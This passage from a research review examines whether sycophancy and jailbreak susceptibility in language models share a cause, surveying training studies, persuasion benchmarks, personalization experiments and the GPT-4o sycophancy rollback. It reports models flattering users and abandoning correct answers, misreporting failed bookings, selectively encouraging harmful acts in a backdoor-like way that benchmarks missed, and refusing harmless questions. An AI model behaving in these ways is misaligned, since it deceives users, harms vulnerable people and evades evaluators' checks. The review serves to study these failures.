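| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | 0.39 → 0.50 | 0.26 → 0.49 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | 0.39 → 0.68 | 0.26 → 0.56 |
| OLMo-3 32B Instruct | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.25 → 0.29 |
| OLMo-3 32B Think | 0.35 → 0.33 | 0.25 → 0.25 |
| Tülu-3 8B | 0.06 → 0.12 | 0.13 → 0.23 |
| Tülu-3 70B | 0.20 → 0.13 | 0.23 → 0.15 |

Post-training made the smaller models more likely to give in to the user on factual questions, but made Tülu-3 70B less likely to. For OLMo-3 32B Instruct, whether post-training raised or lowered this tendency depends on the format. The 7B Think model gave in more than its Instruct counterpart on both kinds of question, but it had to give its verdict without reasoning first, so the comparison is weak evidence of how thinking models behave in normal use.

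Capitulation also differs slightly from sycophancy because it includes dropping a wrong verdict as well as a right one. The OLMo-3 7B models, though, deferred about as much in both cases. Deference in the Instruct model was 0.42 when the planted verdict was correct and 0.38 when it was incorrect. In the Think model, it was 0.40 and 0.39.

Post-training changes these averages less clearly than it changes the questions on which a model gives way. Hermes-3 and Meta's Instruct model share the Llama-3.1 8B base, but in the peanut example, an opposing opinion raised the probability of abandoning the verdict from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes-3 and only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's model. For each released model, Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions would have the largest effects, after accounting for how earlier checkpoints answered without pressure. For Tülu-3 8B, using the checkpoint after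 preference training removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while using a model trained differently from the same base removed 19%. Preference training may therefore matter a good deal for which questions a model is sycophantic on, even if it changes the overall amount of sycophancy very little.

### How preference data can reward agreement

In 2023, Anthropic researchers reported a preference for replies that match the user's beliefs, which remained after they controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out how such a preference could change a model's behavior.

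People first compare pairs of replies to the same prompt. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that they prefer reply y₁ to reply y₀ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₀) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y₁) − r(y₀)))

The reward model is trained to assign scores r that reproduce raters' choices. If raters choose a reply that endorses the user's false belief over one that corrects it 73% of the time, the endorsing reply scores about 1 point higher.

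Training against those scores then shifts the language model toward

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · e^{βr(x, y)}

where π_base is the model before this stage, x is the prompt, and β is how strongly training pursues reward. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the model endorsed the false belief 20% of the time beforehand and that every endorsement scores 1 point more than every correction. With β = 1 it will endorse the belief 40% of the time, and with β = 2, 65%. A model that started at 1% would reach only 2.7% with β = 1. Preference training in this account amplifies a tendency that the model already has, which agrees with the finding that many models are sycophantic before it begins.

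When training optimizes only weakly for reward, the effect depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement to correction, so a majority preferring agreement isn't enough to produce it. For example, suppose raters compare ten corrections with agreeing replies. In nine of the comparisons they prefer the agreeing reply 55% of the time, and in the tenth they prefer the correction 90% of the time. The log-odds of preferring agreement add up to about 1.8 across the first nine and are −2.2 for the tenth, so the reward favors correction on average. Under stronger training, a few replies with very high rewards can dominate, and the direction can change again.

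Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested how often public reward models favor agreement. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of prompts in which a user states a false belief. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those prompts as the number of candidates grew, and less common on the others. A model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than before that training.

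So some of these prompts rewarded agreement, but most favored correction. It's unclear why raters would favor agreement. They may like replies that seem supportive of the user, as the common-root hypothesis requires. Or they may share the user's misconception and think the wrong reply is right. In that case the model would learn to repeat popular errors and wouldn't need to represent what the user wants. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suggest that the bias from shared misconceptions should be strongest when the person who writes the prompt also rates the replies, but they haven't tested this.

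The evidence about raters' motives is better where no fact is in dispute. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the poster they weren't at fault in 51% of cases. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict and read a sycophantic or non-sycophantic reply. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds.

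People who got the sycophantic version rated its responses about 9% higher in quality in both experiments. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Among people discussing their own conflicts, the sycophantic version made them rate themselves as 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Such ratings would reward a model for advice that leaves people worse at judging their own behavior. But neither experiment trained a model on those ratings, and a 9% advantage is small enough that other qualities of a reply could outweigh it.

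### Training directly on user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on what users liked, with other language models playing the users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and repeatedly updated it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its own replies. In simulated therapy, some users wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and rated the model highly when it supported them. The model learned to encourage them and even advise them on how to do it. In political conversations, it learned to agree with extreme views. When a booking tool failed, it told users their bookings had gone through.

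Of these training studies, this one comes closest to producing both failures from one incentive. Rewarding user satisfaction made the model more agreeable and overrode some of its safety training. But the users in the therapy conversations were open about what they wanted, so the result doesn't show that a false context would have worked better on the trained model than on the original.

When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and appropriate advice to the rest. In one demonstration, it answered two nearly identical histories differently because only one described the user as gullible. This selectivity could come from a user model, with the model inferring what each user wants and replying accordingly. But it also appeared when the histories didn't describe susceptible users as gullible. Any detail that reliably predicted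 the rating may have been enough, in which case the model had learned a trigger without representing anything as general as what the user wants. The researchers compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular cue sets off.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. Scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks often stayed the same after training, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores matched the original model's. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, improved benchmark scores but did little to stop the harmful therapy advice. If real training can have similarly selective effects, a developer could measure no rise in either failure and still have a model that flatters or assists the users most likely to reward it. Whether it can is very uncertain, because the users were simulated and nobody knows how many real people would give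 such feedback.

### Training for warmth

Warmth training changes a model's style and doesn't explicitly reward it for agreeing. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real chatbot conversations and had the replies rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o. On factual and medical questions, errors rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

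More than half of that 11-point increase has nothing to do with agreeing with the user, since the warm models made 6.8 points more errors even when the user stated neither a belief nor a feeling. The extra errors do seem to come from warmth, because when the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below.

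The effect of warmth on accuracy seems to depend on the task and on how broadly the model applies warmth. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) tested this by prompting models for warmth rather than training them. Asking GPT-4o-mini for warmth in every reply cut its trivia accuracy from 73% to 62%, while asking for empathy only where it suited the conversation gave the best trivia score. Under the general warmth prompt, a Llama model's math score rose from 39% to 65%, probably because the detailed instructions helped it reason, but its score on a medical test halved.

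Ibrahim and colleagues found that the warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates on AdvBench, a standard set of such requests. Warmth training therefore made the models more sycophantic without making them generally more compliant. The requests in AdvBench are blunt, though, so the test could have missed a weakness to context-based jailbreaks.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found less reassuring results in four smaller models. Their "jailbreak" test also consists of harmful instructions (300 in total) and isn't clearly about false contexts. Training on general warm replies raised the jailbreak success rate in two of the four models. Training on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of emotional conversations, raised it from 40% to 75% in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 60% to 88% in Mistral-7B and from 37% to 59% in SmolLM3-3B.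 It fell slightly in Llama-3.1-8B, but that model had granted 94% of the requests before the training, so the rate had little room to rise.

Even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken refusals, so without a cold-style control it's hard to say that warmth was responsible. In a more informative comparison, Cheung and Yang rewrote the users' messages in the training data to sound skeptical and disagreeable but left the assistant's replies unchanged. The models recovered much of their safety, but they were no warmer than the originals, or even colder. Pairing the disagreeable users with warm, calming replies restored the warmth and kept the safety gain. This suggests that a friendly tone doesn't itself cause the harm. The models may instead have learned from the original conversations to go along with whatever an agreeable user proposes, which would fit the common-root hypothesis. However, Cheung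 and Yang chose low agreeableness because it had scored best on the same safety test in a pilot with Llama, so the results for the other three models are stronger evidence.

### The problem of sign

Post-training usually teaches a model to refuse as well as to help, so it can make a model more sycophantic while making it grant fewer harmful requests. Whether this contradicts the common-root hypothesis depends on the measure, because the hypothesis is about how much a false context raises the share of harmful requests granted, not about the share itself. Suppose a base model grants 80% of harmful requests, with or without a false context, and the released model grants 5% of plain requests and 40% of those with a false context. The attack success rate has halved, but the false context now adds 35 percentage points, when before it added none.

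The mathematics of preference training shows why the two failures needn't move together. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove their result for any behavior that can be scored from a reply. If g is the score, then for weak training

change in average g ≈ β · Cov(g, r)

so the behavior becomes more common if replies that show it tend to earn higher rewards. For sycophancy, the relevant replies are those to users with false beliefs. For jailbreaks, they are replies to disguised harmful requests. Raters could reward agreement in the first case and refusal in the second, and a single round of training would then raise sycophancy and lower jailbreak susceptibility. If raters were taken in by the disguise and rewarded the helpful reply, both would rise.

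Gupta et al. and Huang and Cai measured changes in answers, not refusals, so their studies test only the sycophancy half of the prediction. Jailbreak results for the same OLMo-3 and Tülu-3 checkpoints would test the other half if reported separately for plain and disguised requests at each training stage. Averaging the two kinds of request and measuring only before and after post-training would mix the effects of learning to help with those of learning to refuse.

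### Why a shared stage isn't a shared mechanism

Even if such tests showed both failures rising during supervised fine-tuning, the two could have different causes. That stage also teaches a model to take turns in a conversation, follow instructions and write in an assistant's style, and any of these could affect only one of the failures. For instance, learning to take instructions from the user might weaken refusals, while imitating polite replies might make the model agree too readily.

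During the training of OLMo-3 7B, one form of sycophancy, giving way to a stated opinion, began to rise about 2,000 steps before another, giving way to a bare challenge such as "Are you sure?" Across the released models that Huang and Cai examined, knowing which questions a model gave way on under one kind of pressure removed a median of only 2% of the remaining error in predicting which it gave way on under the other. If two kinds of yielding to the user can be this separate, sycophancy and jailbreak susceptibility could easily develop at the same time for different reasons.

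A more direct test would be to train two copies of the same checkpoint on preference data that contains no harmful requests and differs only in whether it rewards agreement with users' false beliefs. If the copy rewarded for agreement also became easier to fool with a false context, something it learned from that training must have carried over. A third copy, rewarded for following misleading cues unrelated to the user, would help distinguish a tendency to please users from a general tendency to follow cues.

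## Behavioural experiments that measure both failures

If one tendency causes both failures, models that readily give in to users about facts should also give in about harm. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) examined this by arguing with nine models about both. Their test, DuET-PD, uses 1,300 hard multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, in fields such as law and health, and 946 from SALAD-Bench, each with only one safe option.

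The model first answers without any pressure. A simulated user then spends three turns arguing for a wrong answer if the model was right, or for the right answer if it was wrong. Every message asserts that a particular option is correct. The simplest version adds nothing else, while six others add reasoning, evidence, the backing of an expert or an institution, or an appeal to positive or negative emotions. After each turn, the researchers ask the original question again but leave this check out of the conversation.

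The table gives the percentage of correct answers that each model abandoned after three turns of misleading persuasion, averaged over the seven versions.

| Model | Knowledge questions | Safety questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.1 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3 | 24.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.8 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.8 | 44.1 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 73.3 | 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 83.1 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7 | 75.1 |
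| Llama-3-8B | 95.2 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 94.2 |

Every model resisted better on safety questions than on knowledge questions, but the models rank in nearly the same order in both columns (the rank correlation is about 0.87, where 1 would mean an identical order). The main exception is Gemma-2-9B, which gave way on most knowledge questions but relatively few safety questions.

The table also contains three pairs of older and newer models, and in each pair the newer one gave way more often in both domains. The largest jump was from Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B. Tan and colleagues suggest that heavier preference training may have made the newer models more agreeable, but they didn't test this, and three pairs of small models are weak evidence for a trend. The newer Mistral and Qwen models chose the safe option about 15 percentage points more often than the older ones before any persuasion,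 so less safe initial answers don't seem to be the reason in those two pairs.

The safety half of DuET-PD is closer to a test of factual sycophancy about dangerous subjects than to a context-based jailbreak, so these results don't strongly support the common-root hypothesis. A model can recognize the safe answer to a multiple-choice question and still write something dangerous when a request is disguised. Being persuaded to choose an unsafe option also doesn't help anyone do harm. The simulated user never claims a false identity or an innocent purpose, as a user might in a context-based jailbreak.

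The models' behaviour also looks more like giving too much weight to an assertion than like trying to please the user. Bare repetition made the seven open models abandon 76% of their correct answers, more than any elaborate appeal did, and emotional appeals were the least effective at 66%. The two GPT models gave way more often to evidence (41%) than to repetition (32%) or emotion (34–35%).

### Longer arguments with current models

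Emotion seems to matter more when the user can adapt. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns, choosing a new tactic after each reply. The user took a false fact for granted in one set of 100 questions and a stereotype in another set of 100. A model "collapsed" if it ended up asserting the false fact or the stereotype as a general truth (or, in a few cases, if it never gave the correct position).

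| Model | Collapsed on false facts | Collapsed on stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 20% |

As in DuET-PD, the models resisted better on the ethical questions and ranked in the same order on both kinds of question. With only four models, the two rankings would match by chance about one time in 24. Tang and colleagues think the models did better on stereotypes because harmlessness training penalizes endorsing them, while models get no comparable training in standing by a fact.

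The models' positions weakened after 44% of emotional appeals, compared with 20–26% for the other kinds of tactic. But the simulated user picked its tactics in response to the conversation, so it may have used emotional appeals when a model's position was already weakening.

Four of the models Tang and colleagues tested show some of their reasoning, and in 50–89% of the collapses examined, depending on the model and the scenario, that reasoning still contained the correct position. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro described agreeing as a lie in its reasoning and planned a corrective note, but left the note out of its reply. Such cases fit the "satisfying" half of the hypothesis, because the model gave in even though its reasoning still held the correct position. They are weaker evidence about harmful requests, because the ethical half of SPINE, like the safety half of DuET-PD, tests what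 a model will agree with rather than what it will help to do.

### Training a model to hold its ground

Tan and colleagues also used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B, the most persuadable model they tested, on half of their questions. One version rewarded the model only for resisting misleading arguments. A balanced version also rewarded it for accepting valid corrections. The table shows the results on the other half.

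| Training | Knowledge: right answers abandoned | Knowledge: corrections accepted | Safety: right answers abandoned | Safety: corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Resistance only | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Balanced | 73.5% | 89.4% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

Training only for resistance to persuasion produced a model that rarely accepted correction. Training that balanced resistance with openness to correction raised accuracy on safety questions under misleading persuasion from 4.21% to 76.54% and left the model about as open to correction as before. A system prompt asking the model to be cautious helped far less, and the model still abandoned 81% of its correct safety answers.

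On knowledge questions, however, the balanced training raised accuracy under misleading persuasion only from 1.25% to 9.93%. If a single willingness to yield explained both failures, one might expect the same training to reduce them by similar amounts. But Llama-3.1-8B got only 37% of the knowledge questions right to begin with, against 72% of the safety questions, so many of its correct knowledge answers may have been close to guesses, which could explain the gap. In any case, the training data covered both domains, so we can't tell from the experiment whether learning to resist in one carries over to the other.

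### One judge, two scores

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, comes closer to measuring sycophancy and compliance in the same replies. It starts from the premise that a pass-or-fail safety test records whether a model refused but not how far it went to please the user. The audit covers 8,830 responses from eight Gemini variants across three generations. Its 350 prompts fall into seven categories, from faulty logic to unethical proposals, and each ran with no special instruction, with a short one, and with a long one. One of the eight variants, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, scored the responses, including its own, from 1 to 5 for sycophancy, for untruthfulness and for compliance.

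Sycophancy and compliance were moderately correlated (0.36), so more sycophantic responses also tended to be more compliant. There are several reasons to discount this correlation.

The same judge gave both scores in a single pass, so a generally bad impression of a response could have raised both. The scales also overlap by design. A response that appropriately refuses or stays neutral gets the lowest sycophancy score, so refusing can lower both scores. The correlation also pools responses with and without the special instructions. Because the instructions lowered both scores, pooling would create some correlation even if the scores were unrelated under any one instruction.

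The biggest problem is that many of the prompts asked for nothing harmful. If a user demands praise for a silly invention, complying means flattering the user. Keough had four judges score a sample of 1,200 responses and searched their written comments for remarks that the prompt hadn't asked for anything harmful. Such remarks appeared in 26% of all votes. The share was 52% for prompts seeking approval of a lifestyle choice and 0.2% for unethical proposals. Much of the 0.36 may therefore come from responses that gave users the flattery they requested.

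The scores are also shaky. On the 73 responses that people also rated, the judge's sycophancy scores had a correlation of only 0.23 with the human scores. Keough was one of the five human raters, and three of the five were family members.

With no special instruction, the average sycophancy score was 3.27 for demands for praise and 1.72 for unethical proposals. A model can evidently give in easily to demands for praise while being fairly resistant to unethical proposals. But refusal training targets unethical requests directly and could be suppressing a tendency that shows elsewhere, so this difference isn't strong evidence against a common root.

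Changes between generations are more informative. From Gemini 2.0 to 2.5, the share of praise demands that the models resisted fell from 90% to 80%, then recovered to 87% in Gemini 3.0. The share of unethical proposals they resisted fell from 96% to 93%, then returned to 96%. Both shares moved in the same direction, but the change for unethical proposals was about a quarter as large. These shares are averages over all three instruction conditions. The models resisted nearly everything when instructed, so the averages probably understate the changes.

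The short instruction told the models to put truth above agreement and to challenge false premises. It cut the average sycophancy score from 2.21 to 1.16, and the score for praise demands from 3.27 to 1.28. It also raised the share of unethical proposals the models rejected from 85% to 100%, although it didn't mention harm. The longer instruction, which took the models through a series of reasoning steps, reduced sycophancy less than the short one in seven of the eight variants.

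The hypothesis predicts that an instruction against sycophancy will also improve refusals, as this one did. But some of the "unethical proposals" were requests for agreement. In one, a user wanted to claim 90% of their house as a home office on their taxes and asked the model to validate their protest. The instruction applies directly to such a prompt, so no transfer between the two failures is needed to explain the result. Keough also used only adversarial prompts, so a model that disagreed with everything would have done just as well.

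### Changing only the user

A better design keeps the request the same and changes who seems to be making it. In a 2026 study for the research organization Transluce, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models identical tasks under 280 user identities. Each identity appeared in an email address and a memory file, much as it does when people use Anthropic's coding tool. The users were 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields, and 70 ordinary members of the public.

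One of the tasks was a set of borderline requests that could be either harmless or harmful. A separate judge, which didn't know who the user was, recorded whether Claude refused, whether it gave substantive help and whether it seemed suspicious. Well-known AI people got outright refusals about as often as anyone else, but the tone and content of the replies varied a lot from person to person. Compared with ordinary users, Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, met suspicion 7.3 percentage points less often and got substantive help 8.1 points more often. The linguist Emily Bender met suspicion 14 points more often and got help 13 points less often. (These are reactions to names in the training data and say nothing about how either person behaves.)

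Who the user appears to be can change how much a model trusts the same request. The effect isn't universal, because the researchers found no significant shifts in suspicion toward particular people when they repeated the study on GLM-5.2. Claude's reasoning also rarely revealed the effect, mentioning the user's identity in fewer than 1% of trials.

It is harder to tell whether the same users also got more agreement, because none of the tasks had the user state an opinion for Claude to accept or reject. With well-known AI people, Claude graded AI replies 0.11 points lower out of 10 and was 1.4 points less confident that it would act as it had said it would. With Askell, that confidence fell by 5 points. Claude became more critical with some of the people it trusted more, but this isn't clear evidence against sycophancy. The replies it graded were supposedly its own, not the user's, and a safety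 researcher may well prefer a model that doubts itself.

In an earlier study, *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) added a short user self-description before factual questions whose answers don't depend on who is asking. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 88% of a set of trivia questions correctly with no description, 49% when the user seemed credulous and 42% when the user seemed adversarial. The newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at about 92% on the same questions, but on a harder set its accuracy fell from 32% to 15% for credulous users and to 16% for skeptical ones.

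These errors aren't factual sycophancy, because the users hadn't proposed any answers. Claude 3 Sonnet often patronized credulous users, lecturing them about critical thinking instead of answering. Akpinar and colleagues also analyzed 2,000 cases in which a user's unrelated self-description changed whether the model answered correctly. In 229 cases, the model withheld knowledge because of the user's presumed intent, and in 65 it refused to answer a neutral question because of an ethical association with the user. For example, when a user who described himself as a skilled safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli, the model replied that it couldn't help with illegal activities.

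The safecracker's question is like a context-based jailbreak in reverse, because a true but irrelevant context makes an innocent question look harmful. This result supports the claim that inferred intent influences refusals, at least in models from 2025 and earlier. The results for credulous users are evidence against the idea that a model will agree with someone it sees as easily led. More often, the models treated a mismatch between the person and the question as a reason not to answer. For example, a model told a swimmer who asked about the hovercraft that the question didn't seem related to swimming.

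### Models that remember the user

Many chatbots now store facts about their users, which gives them more to infer from. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) compared replies from nine models with and without a description of the user's age, personality and circumstances. A judge model then chose which reply in each pair showed more of a given quality, such as validation. If the description made no difference, the judge would choose the reply written with it 50% of the time.

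On posts from people a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong, the personalized reply was more validating in 64% of pairs and more hedged in 68%, but it was no more likely to excuse the person. When users asked for personal advice, personalized replies were again warmer but accepted the user's framing of the problem less often. In debates, the personalized reply was more open to the user's opinion in 70% of pairs. On factual questions, information about the user didn't consistently make the models more sycophantic.

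In the debate experiment, users whose descriptions suggested that they liked validation got more open replies than other users. Kelley and Riedl also tested one of the models, Qwen3-235B, with neutral text in place of the description, and the effect disappeared. Even a bare list of demographic facts brought it back. If irrelevant text in general caused the shift, neutral text should have caused some of it. These results are some of the better behavioral evidence that a model's inferences about what users want affect its social sycophancy, though the users were artificial and the judge was a small model, GPT-4o-mini.

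Results with real users are less clear. *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (Zewe) describes a study in which researchers at MIT and Penn State collected two weeks of everyday chatbot conversations from 38 people and gave them to five models as context. The context made four of the five more agreeable when giving personal advice, and a condensed profile of the user had the largest effect. However, unrelated text from synthetic conversations also made some of the models more agreeable, which supports cue sensitivity, or at least an effect of context length.

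Unlike agreeableness, political mirroring requires a model to infer the user's views. The models moved toward those views only when the conversations revealed them, and users said the models had understood their politics correctly about half the time.

A larger comparison, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), also links inappropriate agreement to information about the user. Placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with an increase in all 14 models. Conversation relevant to the user, without a profile, raised it by only 1.7 to 2.6 points. The profiles were synthetic and deliberately explicit, so the effect is probably smaller when a chatbot's memory is sparse or noisy.

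Memory can also make harmful requests more successful. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tests harmful requests tailored to a particular user's life. Models granted these requests more often when they had memory of the user, apparently because the user's history made the purpose seem legitimate, an effect the paper calls "intent legitimation". Without memory, the tailored requests succeeded about as often as ordinary versions. The effect was larger for emotionally sensitive or dependent users and smallest for a user whose history was mainly daily routines.

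This resembles a context-based jailbreak, except that the context comes from the model's memory and may be true. Together with the studies of agreement, it shows that giving a model information about its user can increase both failures. One version of Qwen3-235B was among the models that became most validating in Kelley and Riedl's experiments, and a version also granted more of the harmful requests. The hypothesis is also consistent with emotionally dependent users getting more harmful help, since a model might be most inclined to comfort them.

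But none of these studies measured both agreement and harmful compliance with the same profiles. A profile that suggests loneliness might make a model more validating, while one that mentions a laboratory job might make it less suspicious. Researchers could give one model a range of profiles and, with each, ask it about a false belief and make a borderline request. If the profiles that most increased agreement also most reduced suspicion, a shared user model would be a likely explanation. If different profiles produced the two effects, the failures would have little in common beyond using the same memory. Profiles are still text, so researchers would also want to check the result by editing the model's internal representation of the user.

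### Changing the assistant instead

Sycophancy can also change with the character the assistant plays, even when the user stays the same. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, gave 13 small open models 275 characters to play, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. They used a standard personality questionnaire to measure how agreeable each character was, then presented 4,950 opinions and asked the model to agree. In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic. The correlation reached 0.87 in Llama-3.1-8B but was −0.48 in GPT-OSS-20B, the largest model in the study.

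Most characters were less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with 36% of the opinions when it had no assigned character and with about 5% on average when it played one. The default assistant may be an unusually agreeable character. If so, some sycophancy would come from how the model represents itself, and modeling the user better wouldn't necessarily remove it.

This could be a different kind of common root, because an assistant that is eager to please might both flatter users and obey harmful requests. But Shah and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks, and they cite earlier work in which villainous characters, who tend not to be agreeable, raised harmful output by 62%. If agreeable characters flatter more and villainous ones do more harm, changing the assistant's personality could reduce one failure while increasing the other.

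### What correlations across models can show

The obvious statistical test would be to run a standard sycophancy benchmark and a standard jailbreak benchmark on many models and check whether the scores correlate. DuET-PD, SPINE and the Gemini audit don't report such a correlation. Irpan and colleagues measured both failures in the same models, but they were testing a remedy. Even if a study found a correlation, general capability could explain it.

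Suppose that across a group of models, capability has a correlation of −0.7 with sycophancy and also −0.7 with attack success, because better models do better on both tests. The two failures will then have a correlation of about 0.49 with each other, even if nothing else connects them. The standard way to adjust for this is a partial correlation:

r(S,J | C) = (r_SJ − r_SC · r_JC) / √((1 − r_SC²)(1 − r_JC²))

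Here S is sycophancy, J is jailbreak susceptibility, C is capability, and each r on the right is an ordinary correlation between two of them. In the example, the numerator is 0.49 − 0.49, so the adjusted correlation is zero.

Capability can also hide a real connection between the two failures. More capable models might be less sycophantic (a correlation of −0.6) but easier to jailbreak (+0.5), perhaps because they can follow complicated or encoded requests that confuse weaker models. If the raw correlation between the failures were zero, the correlation after adjusting for capability would be about 0.43.

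*Safetywashing* (2024) gives a method for identifying safety benchmarks that mostly track capability. It combines each model's scores on many capability tests into one number, then correlates that number with scores on each safety benchmark across models. The link between capability and jailbreak resistance may be fairly weak. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.26 between the two among models from the same developer, with the sign varying by developer. *PropensityBench* (2025), which scores how inclined models are toward unsafe behavior, reports a correlation of only 0.10 between safety and general quality. Links this weak could not by themselves produce much of a correlation between the two failures.

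For sycophancy, even the direction of the link is uncertain. In the experiments by Seo and colleagues, larger models adopted users' wrong opinions less often. But *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares six languages within each model and finds that models tended to abandon correct answers more often in the languages where they were initially more accurate.

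The choice of test also matters. *Safety, or Just Capability?* scored 22 models with a single well-known role-play jailbreak, and 11 of them refused every request. A test that gives half the models the same score will understate any association. With three jailbreaks, the correlation with another measure of harmful compliance rose from 0.50 to 0.72 after adjusting for capability.

Different sycophancy tests don't always give consistent results. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) applied several kinds of pressure to models that interpret medical images. Across models, the correlations between sycophancy under different kinds of pressure ranged from −0.51 to 0.80. A researcher could therefore find a positive or a negative link between sycophancy and jailbreak susceptibility, depending on which kind of sycophancy they measured.

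In the DuET-PD results, the rank correlation between giving way to persuasion on knowledge and giving way on safety is 0.87. Adjusting for each model's MMLU-Pro accuracy before persuasion lowers it only to 0.85, so accuracy explains very little of it. But the sample is only nine models, eight of them in pairs from the same developers, and one exam is a crude measure of capability. The knowledge and safety halves of the test also share a format and style of argument, which could explain why the models rank so similarly on both.

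But adjusting for capability can also remove evidence of a common root. If more capable models are better at working out what users want, and this makes them both more sycophantic and easier to deceive, then capability is part of how the common root operates. Comparing one model's behaviour across different users avoids this problem because its capability stays the same.

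## What deployed models show

Another way to hold capability roughly constant is to compare two versions of the same product. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering. The update changed the last phase of training rather than the base model. If the flattering version was also easier to jailbreak, that would be good evidence for the common-root hypothesis.

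### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem, and that night it edited the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that, as well as complimenting users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

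*The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg case in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it supplied. The reply was sycophantic and granted a harmful request, but it wasn't a jailbreak, because the user's story made the request look more dangerous, not less.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI had found each change beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Memory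 made some sycophantic conversations worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

The OpenAI case resembles the experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which training on simulated users' ratings produced harmful encouragement, but it involved real users and a commercial model. It is fairly strong evidence that rewarding user approval can cause social sycophancy, though not conclusive, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

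OpenAI's tests missed the problem because none of its pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. The evaluations it did run looked good, and in an A/B test, a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update. This kind of A/B test is poorly suited to catching sycophancy, since people who enjoy flattery will rate the flattering version higher.

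OpenAI doesn't report in either account whether jailbreak resistance changed. It says it runs safety checks before an A/B test, and that the checks able to block a launch focus mostly on direct harm by malicious users. The update presumably passed these checks, so the updated model probably wasn't dramatically more willing to grant harmful requests. The checks could still have missed an increased susceptibility to prompts that give a false context.

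### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the models, so the results mostly reflect the models themselves.

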